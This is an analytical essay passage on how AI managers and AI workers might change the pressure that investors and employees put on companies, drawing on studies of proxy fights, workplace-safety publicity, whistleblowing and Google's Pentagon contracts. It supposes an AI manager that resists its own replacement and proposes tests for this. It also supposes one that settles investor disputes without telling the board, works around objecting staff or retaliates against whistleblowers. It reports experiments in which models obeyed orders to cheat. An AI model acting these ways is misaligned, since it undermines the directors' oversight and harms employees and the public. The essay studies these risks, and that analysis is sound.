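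Many funds that advertise their social responsibility never ask companies to change. Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and Ringgenberg (2023), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, found that these funds held companies with less pollution, safer workplaces and more satisfied employees. But the companies already behaved that way, and the funds' ownership did not improve their behavior, even when a lot of new money flowed into the funds. The funds also made little use of shareholder proposals. This fits the arithmetic of divestment, since buying shares in good companies should have about as little effect as selling shares in bad ones.

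Talks with companies seem to work better when a vote might follow. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that campaigners withdrew 132 of the 482 environmental and social proposals they filed in the first half of 2025, or 27%. In the first half of 2026 they withdrew 54 of 275, or 20%. Mishra's explanation is that companies expected the proposals to attract few votes and were less willing to negotiate. Campaigners may also have settled more disputes privately without filing anything, which would make the fall look worse than it was.

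An AI manager could make the same forecast and reach the same conclusion. If it expected a proposal to win 10% of the votes, it would have no financial reason to offer anything. A human chairman might still offer something to avoid defending the company's record in front of a room of angry shareholders.

### Fights for board seats

Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. In a proxy contest, an investor nominates its own candidates for the board and asks the other shareholders to support them. A proxy is a form on which shareholders authorise someone else to cast their votes at a shareholder meeting.

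Hedge funds put pressure on companies mainly for profit. Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas (2008) studied American campaigns from 2001 to 2006 in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*. The funds got all or part of what they wanted in two-thirds of cases, although they seldom sought control and were usually not confrontational. The target's shares rose by about 7% more than expected around the announcement and did not fall back during the following year. Chief executives' chance of losing their jobs rose by almost ten percentage points, and their average pay fell by just under $1m.

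Proxy contests also hurt directors. *Shareholder Democracy in Play* (Fos and Tsoutsoura, 2014) examined all the proxy contests at American companies between 1996 and 2010. Directors whose company faced a contest went on to hold fewer board seats, both there and at companies not involved in the dispute. The paper estimated that the median director who faced a direct threat of removal lost between $1.3m and $2.9m in income until retirement.

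A director who is removed loses a lot of money, whether or not the company gains from her removal. This probably explains why so many companies settle early, since a director who expects to lose $2m has good reason to accept a hedge fund's nominee before the other shareholders vote.

In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, sought seats on the company's board, partly for environmental reasons. The fund argued that Exxon had earned poor returns, had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, and had too few directors with experience of the energy business. Exxon opposed the campaign, but Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, each backed some of its candidates.

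The effect on Exxon's conduct is much harder to see. In January 2022 the company set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60bn. Three months later it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their climate proposal off its ballot. They withdrew the proposal, and a judge later dismissed the case. High oil prices after 2021 made drilling more profitable, so the new directors might still have restrained Exxon. But replacing a quarter of the board did not stop the company from expanding its oil business when it expected to make money from it.

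### What dismissal threatens

If AI managers replace chief executives, shareholders will still be able to vote and elect directors, who can change the management. Replacing an AI manager may even be easier. A board that dismisses a chief executive has to find a successor, may have to pay a large settlement, and often has to overcome the loyalty of colleagues the executive appointed. An AI manager has no employment contract to settle and no personal allies on the board. The directors could also keep it and change its instructions, which is seldom so simple with a person.

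Shareholders might also vote more freely. In 2026 a proposal for an independent chairman at West Pharmaceutical Services won 46.4% of the votes, the highest support for any such proposal that year. Mishra suggests that support was high because Eric Green, who was both chairman and chief executive, had already announced that he would resign, so voting for the proposal did not mean criticising him. If investors hold back votes to spare a person, they would have less reason to do so when the manager is software. But this is only one company and one possible explanation.

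The threat of dismissal may lose more of its force than dismissal itself. Suppose a chief executive expects to earn another $5m if she keeps her job. If a campaign raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, as the hedge funds' campaigns did on average, it costs her an expected $500,000. If she also bears 1% of the company's gains and losses, she would accept a demand that cost the company up to $50m to avoid the campaign. An AI manager that cared only about profit would compare the cost of the demand with the company's expected losses from a fight, such as lawyers' fees and the distraction to directors. If those losses came to $10m, it would refuse any demand that cost more.

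An AI manager would therefore also be harder to bully into bad decisions. In the example, shareholders lose $50m because their chief executive gives in to a demand to keep her job, and that demand might be a hedge fund's order to close a research department. Hedge funds might also find fewer targets, because they profit largely from companies whose managers have neglected an opportunity. Campaigners who want a company to give up profit for the public's benefit would lose more than hedge funds, because they have relied on managers who gave in for their own reasons.

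As long as the law requires human directors, an AI-run company would still have people who fear pressure from investors. The directors in Fos and Tsoutsoura's study personally lost income, and the directors of an AI-run company would too. They could tell the AI manager to concede, but only if they knew about the dispute, and at present chief executives often settle such matters without involving the board. An AI manager that handled investors' letters as routine correspondence might refuse hundreds of requests before any director heard of one.

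It also matters whether the AI manager is indifferent to being replaced. The calculation above assumes it is, but actual systems may not be.

### American rules in 2025 and 2026

American campaigners are losing some of their power to force shareholder votes. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies must print qualifying shareholder proposals in the documents they send out before the annual meeting. A company that wanted to omit a proposal used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that it would not object. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop answering most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026 (Ho, 2026, *SEC's Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*).

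By Mishra's count, companies excluded 21% of environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, pointed out that campaigners had filed only six lawsuits over exclusions, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. He had also suggested a legal argument for excluding advisory proposals altogether, but *Rule 14a-8 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that no company used it that season. Managers may have expected the argument to fail in court, or not wanted to be the first to offend their shareholders.

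The SEC went further on 16 September 2026 and proposed to abolish the rule. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal powers and that state law and companies' own rules should decide which proposals shareholders see. The SEC also proposed to let managers cast a shareholder's vote as they liked on a proposal missing from the company's ballot, unless she had ticked a box to stop them.

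In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026), a shareholder campaigner who opposes the plan, says that the SEC expects it to save companies about $39.6m a year, or $49,000 a proposal, but puts no dollar value on the benefits of the rule. He cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which companies' shares rose by 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. That is a good argument for keeping proposals about how companies are run, but it doesn't show that social proposals pay for themselves. The public comment period closed on 20 November, and McRitchie thinks the final vote could come before the 2027 season.

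Social and environmental proposals were already doing badly. According to Mishra, their number on American ballots fell from 389 in the first half of 2024 to 162 in the first half of 2026, and none of the 162 won a majority. Their average support was 9.7%, down from 10.6% in 2025. Much of the fall in support came from proposals by conservative campaigners who oppose companies' climate and diversity commitments, which averaged only 1.6%. Without them, average support rose from 14.3% to 15.2%. Morningstar reports a similar rise, from 16.8% to 18.0%, in *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026), but warns that it is based on fewer than 100 proposals.

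Some other figures are much higher because they include proposals about how companies are governed, which are more popular. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports average support of 27.9% for all shareholder proposals, and the *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports 30 majority votes in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies. These figures reflect investors' interest in their own rights more than their interest in the public.

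Some of the largest shareholders may also stop voting. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, published in early December, lets advisers agree with clients that follow passive strategies, such as index funds, that the adviser will not vote or will only abstain. It also accepts mirror voting, in which a fund votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's own investors choose, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026).

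Mirror voting would leave the percentages as the other shareholders had set them, so investors who still formed an opinion would have more influence. Engine No. 1 might have lost under mirror voting, because it owned almost no shares itself and needed the index funds' support. Pass-through voting could help campaigners if ordinary savers care about the public even slightly, which is the condition in the theory by Broccardo and colleagues, but only if those savers vote.

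### AI on both sides of the vote

Asset managers vote at thousands of shareholder meetings a year, and few have the staff to study every question. Many have relied on proxy advisers, firms that sell voting recommendations, the largest of which are ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7tn, cut ties with both and adopted an AI system called Proxy IQ (Fortune, 2026). The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to the firm's portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International.

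People at JPMorgan therefore still make the decision. The SEC also seems to want people to decide. Brian Daly, who runs its investment management division, said that month that AI offered advisers "a compelling opportunity" but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). Advisers that accept the right to vote must also investigate enough to reasonably believe that their votes serve the client's interests, whatever software they use.

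A portfolio manager who receives several thousand recommendations will probably look closely at a few contested ones and approve the rest. People would then exercise most of their judgement when they write the system's instructions. They would have to decide whether it should consider only the value of the shares or also what the clients would want for the river, and how sure it should be before it votes against a board. Those decisions would settle most votes months before the meeting.

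If an AI system votes clients' shares under instructions that mention only financial returns, it votes like the selfish majority in the theory, even if most of the clients would have paid $100 for a clean river. Campaigners would then have to rely on selling shares and on consumer boycotts. Selling is nearly useless by Berk and van Binsbergen's figures, so the wording of a voting policy matters more than it looks.

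In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), the SEC official Daly complained that a "small oligopoly" of proxy advisers had gained the power to impose their views on American companies without buying a share. A few AI models could become just as dominant. If several large asset managers used similar models, a campaigner who could not persuade one manager would be unlikely to persuade the others.

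An AI manager would also find AI voters easier to predict. It could show a draft proposal to a similar model, see how that model would probably vote, and offer just enough to keep support below the level that would worry the directors. With human voters, companies sometimes concede because they can't rule out an embarrassing result. Shareholders could make prediction harder by keeping their voting instructions secret, but funds and their clients have good reasons to want those instructions public.

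Even if AI managed the company and cast most of the shareholder votes, people would still write the instructions for both systems, sit on the board and own the shares. They could intervene in any dispute they noticed. But if both systems had handled a dispute correctly under their instructions, neither would have a reason to bring it to people's attention.

### Testing whether fear matters

Researchers could study chief executives who have already announced their retirement. A campaign can't threaten a job they are about to leave, though it can still cost their company money and unseat its directors. If these executives concede to investors about as often as others who face similar demands, the fear of dismissal matters less than it seems. If they concede much less often, an AI manager would probably concede less often too. Departing chief executives may also leave difficult decisions to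 their successors, and the comparison would have to allow for that.

American funds have to publish how they voted, so researchers can test whether AI changes an investor's votes by comparing JPMorgan's record before and after it adopted its AI system, Proxy IQ, with the records of managers that kept their old advisers, on the same proposals. The comparison should concentrate on close votes about social questions, since almost any system will approve the reappointment of an accountant. Executive Order 14366, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed regulators to review the rules on proxy advisers and put political pressure on the whole industry at the same time, so a change at JPMorgan alone would be much better evidence about the AI than a change that all the managers shared.

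AI managers are easier to test directly. Researchers could give one an investor's request that would cost the company $5m, and vary what happens if it refuses. In one version nothing happens, in another the investor sells its shares, in a third 15% of shareholders support an advisory vote, and in a fourth the board replaces the AI. A manager that only maximised profit should refuse in all four, unless replacing it would cost the company more than $5m. If it agreed only in the fourth, it would appear to be trying to avoid replacement, and campaigners could use that to put pressure on it.

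## Pressure from employees

Employees do a company's work, so they can stop it, and they often know about misconduct long before customers or investors do. They can put pressure on a company by leaving or asking for more pay, refusing a task, organising with colleagues, or telling outsiders what they have seen.

Human staff could still resign, strike, refuse orders or report crimes if an AI managed them. If AI replaced the staff as well, nobody would resign or strike, and whether an AI worker refused an order or reported a crime would depend on its training. How much the public would lose in each case depends on why companies listen to their employees now. Some managers may be ashamed to face staff who disapprove of them, while others consider only what a dispute will cost.

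### Workplace safety and the local newspaper

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, can inspect only a small share of workplaces. In 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of about 8 million. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The agency did not announce the rule publicly.

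Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. A company with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was far more likely to end up in the newspaper. Johnson compared later violations at other workplaces near each company. Where OSHA had issued a press release, its inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). That is a larger drop than the 48% that an inspection typically produces at the inspected workplace.

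Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a more cautious figure of at least 40. Serious accidents also became rarer. In the draft, inspections that followed a death, or an accident that hospitalized three or more workers, fell by 47% over three years.

The improvement happened only where unions were strong. The draft measured union strength by how often inspectors had found a union present in each county. In counties above the median, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces, whether or not those workplaces had a union. There was no improvement in the other counties or in "right-to-work" states, whose laws weaken unions by letting workers covered by a union contract decline to pay dues.

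Shame alone can't explain this pattern. Factory owners in states with weak unions also have neighbours who read the local paper, so if fear of a humiliating article were enough to make owners fix hazards, safety should have improved at least a little there too. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly responses from workers, who could use the publicity to demand safer conditions or higher wages. An AI manager could forecast those responses, so if its staff were human, it should react to the press releases much as human managers did.

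This conclusion is not certain, because places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways. People there may think worse of an employer who endangers workers. Publicity might then hurt a manager more both at work and socially, and the comparison can't separate these two effects.

Managers might also have feared OSHA rather than their workers. Johnson reasoned that if they had taken the press releases as a sign of what OSHA was cracking down on, they would mainly have corrected the kinds of violation the releases described. But other kinds of violation fell at least as much.

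But workers can bring the inspectors in themselves. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied 554 of these press releases between 2003 and 2023 and more than a million tips to OSHA. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. The increase occurred mainly in states with high union membership, which the paper interprets as a sign that workers there were less afraid of retaliation. The increase faded after about six months.

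The extra tips led to 172 more inspections, or roughly one for every three press releases. Johnson thinks one press release has the same effect as 210 inspections, so the extra inspections can't have produced most of the improvement. Managers seem to have reacted to what their workers might do, whether or not the workers did it.

In these cases, workers were protecting themselves. The studies don't show that staff would fight as hard over a polluted river or a misled customer, and a company without human staff would have no workers to injure. The studies also suggest that publicity has little effect inside a company unless someone there can act on it.

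### What a bad name costs in wages

Even without a union, workers can ask for more money to work for a company they dislike. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested whether they accept less from a company they admire. A real start-up advertised a short job on Elance, a website where freelancers bid for work. Freelancers who received information about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less than those who did not.

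The result was weaker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small tasks, where Burbano recruited workers for a fictitious company. The information made little difference to the average worker, but the best performers, who normally asked for more pay than the others, gave up that extra amount. Burbano's survey suggested that workers saw good conduct towards the public as a sign that the company would treat them fairly too. If so, this pressure doesn't require idealistic staff, because selfish workers also prefer an employer they can trust.

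Neither experiment tested what regular employees demand after a scandal. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2020) used surveys, laboratory experiments and official records to study work that people consider immoral. Such work pays more in both the records and the laboratory, and the people who take it tend to be those who mind it least.

A company with 1,000 employees who earn $60,000 each would pay an extra $3m a year if its reputation raised wages by 5%. That equals the entire staff cost in the first worked example.

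Higher pay also changes who works there. The people with the strongest objections leave or never apply, and those who remain can live with what the company does. They are less likely to refuse an order or call a journalist. Human staff are therefore probably a weaker check on the worst companies than on respectable ones, so the public would lose less protection if the worst companies replaced their staff with AI.

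### Google's military contracts

In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published AI Principles that included a pledge not to develop weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

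Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes successes like this to AI researchers' shared culture and their bargaining power, meaning their ability to harm an employer's interests while protecting their own. At the time, AI specialists with little or no experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and employers could not easily replace them. Outside Google, 50 researchers threatened to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over its links with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

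Google's staff did not regard Maven as a lasting victory. In August 2018, they learned of a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and two of them wrote anonymously that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end a rule that forced full-time staff to take complaints to private arbitration.

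Google dropped the weapons pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, and in April 2026 it announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had tried to prevent the deal. In his July 2026 essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes having lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, drafting a framework of limits for government contracts and finally messaging the chief executive directly. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Nobody evaluated the framework, and Google signed. Turner adds that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted afterwards that the AI principles "haven't changed".

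Other staff resigned. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the contracts in June. *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that a group of DeepMind employees quit in protest in October and that others were preparing to leave. Employees also said some colleagues kept quiet because they feared for their careers.

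*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes one of those who left, a research engineer named Sofia Liguori. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working by combining sick leave with holiday. She had been developing AI to route electricity more efficiently through the grid, so Google lost some work on saving energy when she resigned. Her resignation probably did nothing to slow the military work, which the company had presumably given to people who objected less.

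Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel's government. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract prevents either company from shutting down its services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Once it had signed, Google could not meet protesters' demands without breaking the contract. A far-sighted AI manager might seek clauses like this because campaigners have less reason to press a company that can't concede.

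Protest did win a smaller concession. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff, so the next person to leave should find it easier to speak out.

The 2018 and 2026 outcomes are hard to compare because so much else had changed. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites some evidence that large AI companies were doing more military work with less resistance from staff, while increasingly describing their products as democratic technology in a race with China. In July 2026, In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* asked whether an "increasingly precarious" workforce could still resist such work, which points to weaker bargaining power. Turner describes a Pentagon attempt to intimidate Anthropic, a rival AI developer, so Google's managers may also have thought that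 refusing had become riskier.

All three explanations concern downsides that an AI manager could also weigh. Personal disapproval did not stop the 2026 deal, even though the managers were human and some had met the people who objected. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner asks why he didn't take a firm stand. If human managers already resist that much pressure from colleagues, replacing them with AI would reduce protesters' influence less than the story of Project Maven suggests.

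### Employees who tell outsiders

An employee who can't change a company from inside can still report it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%), the financial regulator (7%) or shareholders (3%). The press and regulators outside finance exposed 13% each. The true share for employees may be higher, since some of the journalists may have had tips from employees that they never disclosed.

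Employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. But speaking up is risky. Employees stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs. Many said they would not do it again.

Money makes employees more willing to risk reporting fraud. Under an American law against defrauding the government, people who report a fraud can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Cases under this law are more likely in healthcare, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7m. An AI worker has no use for a reward and no career to protect, so the law's incentives and protections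 would not affect what it did.

Having fewer human staff also means having fewer witnesses. For the £10bn company in the earlier example, cheating customers paid only if the chance of discovery was below about 8%. Suppose 20 employees know about the scheme, each has a 2% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

so an AI manager that cared only about profit would reject the scheme. If AI did most of the work and only two people knew, the chance would fall to about 4%, and the AI manager would go ahead.

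If 20 employees each had an independent 2% chance of reporting a fraud, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of them would report it. Twenty copies of one AI model would provide much less protection, because they would have had the same training and would probably all make the same choice. If there were a 2% chance that the model was the kind that reports fraud, the chance that at least one copy would report it would also be about 2%. This slightly understates the chance, because copies that see different documents may behave differently.

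### Obeying dishonest orders

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments comparing how people and AI systems respond to an order to cheat. Of the more than 8,000 participants, some acted as principals, who give a task to someone else, and others as agents, who carry it out.

Most of the experiments used a die-roll game. A participant sees the result of a die roll in private and reports it, earning one US cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Participants can earn more by lying, and nobody checks. Over ten rolls, 95% of the people who reported their own results were honest.

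Honesty fell when people handed the reporting to a machine, and it fell furthest when they could avoid spelling out what they wanted:

| How people reported their results | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported their own rolls | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

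A person who sets the dial to profit never has to tell a lie or ask for one. Much the same is true of a company owner who tells an AI manager to maximise profit. Human managers have always received vague orders like this too, but they may hesitate over what they are about to do, and then the person who gave the order has to decide whether to go ahead.

To test the agents, Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI. Another 975 people served as the human agents and earned a bonus for following their instructions. Almost all agents, human and AI, obeyed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents obeyed 42% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest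 behavior*.

In a second game, closer to ordinary life, people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26% of the time and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. Other models also usually obeyed fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. The researchers think the people refused because cheating for someone else made them feel bad, and that the machines had no such feeling to deter them.

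The principals did not generally behave worse because their agent was a machine. When they wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask machines to cheat in the die-roll game any more than they asked people to. In the tax game, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%, a small difference. Using AI staff may therefore have less effect on what managers ask for than on whether the request is carried out.

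Refusal by human employees mainly protects the public against misconduct that many people have to take part in. If a fraud needs three employees to cooperate, and each independently obeys 42% of the time, it goes ahead 7% of the time. With three AI workers that each obey 93% of the time, it goes ahead about 80% of the time, or more if they are copies that decide alike. But if a fraud needs only one human helper, a manager who asks ten people in turn will almost certainly find one, because the chance that all ten refuse is 0.58¹⁰, less than half a percent.

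The experiments probably overstate how often real employees refuse. The human agents who refused lost only a small bonus, and nobody could fire them or give them a bad reference. The whistleblowers' experience suggests that people who need their wages obey orders they would refuse from a stranger online.

They may also overstate how often current AI would obey. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. Researchers could repeat the tests on the models that companies use now, with office tasks such as backdating a safety record. They could also add a version in which the AI worker has a regulator's address and permission to write to it.

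### AI staff that refuse

Developers can train AI workers to refuse, and experiments by Köbis and colleagues offer some support for this. The researchers added short warnings to the instructions, from a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. The warnings reduced cheating, and the explicit ban worked best at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4 usually stopped obeying requests to cheat whichever warning it received, but the warnings had less effect on newer models.

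An AI worker that reliably refused improper orders would have advantages over a human one. It has no rent to pay and no references to lose. People who object less to disreputable work are more likely to end up at companies that do it, but AI workers would not sort themselves this way. A manager also could not keep asking until she found a willing worker, because every copy would give much the same answer. If the developer of a widely used model trained it never to falsify safety records, it would refuse at every company that relied on it, including those where human staff would have given in.

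The main difficulty is that the company chooses the model. In another of the experiments, principals could pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Powerful customers may also want compliant models. The Intercept reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to "rarely say no". A company could also make a model more obedient through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Models would then keep refusing only if every developer insisted on it or a law required it.

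The experiments also tested plain lying, which almost everyone agrees is wrong, whereas most campaigns target legal conduct that people disagree about. Project Maven was legal, and although 3,000 of Google's staff signed the letter, most did not. A human workforce can reflect that disagreement, because a project loses a few people if a few dislike it and may stop if most do. A developer that trained its model to refuse or accept military work would settle the question in advance for thousands of companies, whatever their staff or the public thought.

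An AI worker that refuses a task also does much less than a human protester. Liguori objected to other people's work, which she learned about because she worked at the same company. The AI worker may see only its own small part of a job and be unable to tell what the whole is for. Unless somebody designs it to, it won't ask colleagues what they are working on, gather signatures or threaten to resign if the company goes ahead without it.

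### Replacing the manager and replacing the staff

If an AI manager took over a company with human staff, strikes, wage demands and leaks to the press would still hurt the company. But employees could no longer try to persuade a manager they know, as Turner did, without success, when he asked Dean to lunch and appealed to his conscience. An AI manager would be easier to reach, because it could read every message and answer at once, but if its only goal were profit, it would treat an employee's appeal as information about how likely that employee was to leave.

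An AI manager could also be better at avoiding resistance. With access to staff e-mails, it might predict who would object to a project and assign other people, or divide the work into pieces that looked harmless. Retaliation is harder to predict. A human manager may punish a whistleblower out of anger even when that harms the company, and an AI manager would have no reason to do this. But punishing one whistleblower also discourages others, and an AI manager that expected this to save money might retaliate more consistently than an angry person would.

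Replacing the staff with AI weakens employee pressure more than replacing only the manager. Strikes and refusals disappear, along with most of the witnesses. A human manager also faces less personal pressure, because no employees disapprove of her or raise objections she had not considered, and she has less reason to fear that her conduct will become public.

The other pressures would weaken too, because journalists, regulators and investors learn much of what they know from people inside companies. Tips prompt about 22% of OSHA's inspections. Köbis and colleagues point out that giving work to machines may leave more evidence than giving it to people, since a company can keep a record of every instruction. A regulator with the right to read those records could learn more from them than from any single witness. But the regulator would still need a reason to ask for them, which today is often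 a tip from an employee.

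## How much depends on the manager's own values and fears

If companies give in because their managers are ashamed or afraid, similar companies under similar pressure should behave differently under different managers. If only the company's money matters, the choice of manager should make little difference, since any competent manager would reach much the same forecast. Economists have compared managers in this way for more than twenty years, but mostly to explain debt, acquisitions and tax bills, and seldom how companies respond to campaigners.

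A manager's own influence is hard to measure because boards choose executives who suit their plans. A board that has already decided to clean up its factories may hire someone known for doing so, and the clean-up will then look like her idea. To get around this, researchers follow managers from one company to the next, study companies whose chief executive died or fell ill, or compare executives by traits that boards would not select for, such as having a daughter.

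### Managers who change companies

Much of economics treats managers as interchangeable, so that two companies with the same technology and markets make the same choices whoever runs them. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested this by following slightly more than 500 top managers of large American companies, each of whom had spent at least three years at one company and three at another. For each policy, such as the number of acquisitions in a year, they estimated

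policy = company + year + circumstances + manager

The company term covers what the company normally does, the year term covers the state of the economy, and circumstances include the company's size and profits. The manager term covers whatever stays with the person from one job to the next.

Adding the managers to the model raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. That share rose from 25% to 36% for acquisitions but only from 39% to 41% for debt. If a manager's first company made one more acquisition a year than expected, the second made about half an acquisition a year more than expected. When Bertrand and Schoar repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier, the link disappeared, so the pattern at the second company had not begun before the manager arrived.

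Even so, a board may plan a series of acquisitions and recruit an executive to carry it out. Bertrand and Schoar accept that companies never assign executives at random, and they do not claim to have measured the causal effect of managers.

Later work has cast doubt on the result. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to repeat the study and generally got weaker effects. They then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked, and these invented careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones did. A model with a separate term for each of several hundred people will fit some of the variation by chance. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in a method for estimating how much chief executives affect performance, and the estimate shrank markedly once they corrected for the number of terms.

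Deaths and illnesses are a better test of a chief executive's influence, because boards don't plan them. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that company policies changed no more than usual after a chief executive left for reasons like these. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and found no unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profitability. Policies changed a lot after other departures, and changed more when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this to mean that managers have styles, and that boards know a manager's style when they hire.

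If so, who runs a company matters mainly because it reflects what the board wanted, and a board could ask the same of an AI manager. But boards can select only for traits they can see, such as a candidate's public record of acquisitions, and not for how she would react to an angry neighbour at the school gate. Studying financial policy may therefore be a poor way to detect the effects of shame.

### Daughters and recessions

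*Shaped by Their Daughters* (Cronqvist and Yu, 2017) compared companies' social responsibility ratings according to whether their chief executives had daughters, which boards don't consider when hiring. The ratings cover areas such as diversity, employee relations, the environment and human rights. Among 416 chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, those with a daughter ran companies whose ratings were about 9.1% higher than the median company's, according to the University of Miami (2017), where Cronqvist taught. Money reported a larger figure, 11.9%, from an earlier draft covering 379 companies. Cronqvist suggests that women tend to care more than men about other people's well-being, and that daughters strengthen this sympathy in their parents.

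The sex of a child is close to random, but larger families are more likely to include at least one daughter, so the comparison is only fair between parents with the same number of children. A responsibility rating is also a rough measure. A company can raise its rating by starting a programme for women managers, but that tells us little about whether it would stop polluting a river when residents complained.

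The state of the economy when a manager starts work is also largely a matter of luck. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who began their careers in a recession invested less, borrowed less and ran companies with steadier share prices, but earned a similar return on assets. A board could have noticed this caution and wanted it, which is much less likely with the effects of having daughters.

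### Scruples and skill in tax planning

Tax avoidance is a good subject for this question because it is often legal, saves money and can embarrass the people responsible. It is unclear from ActionAid's campaign over hidden subsidiaries whether directors simply disliked hearing their companies called tax dodgers.

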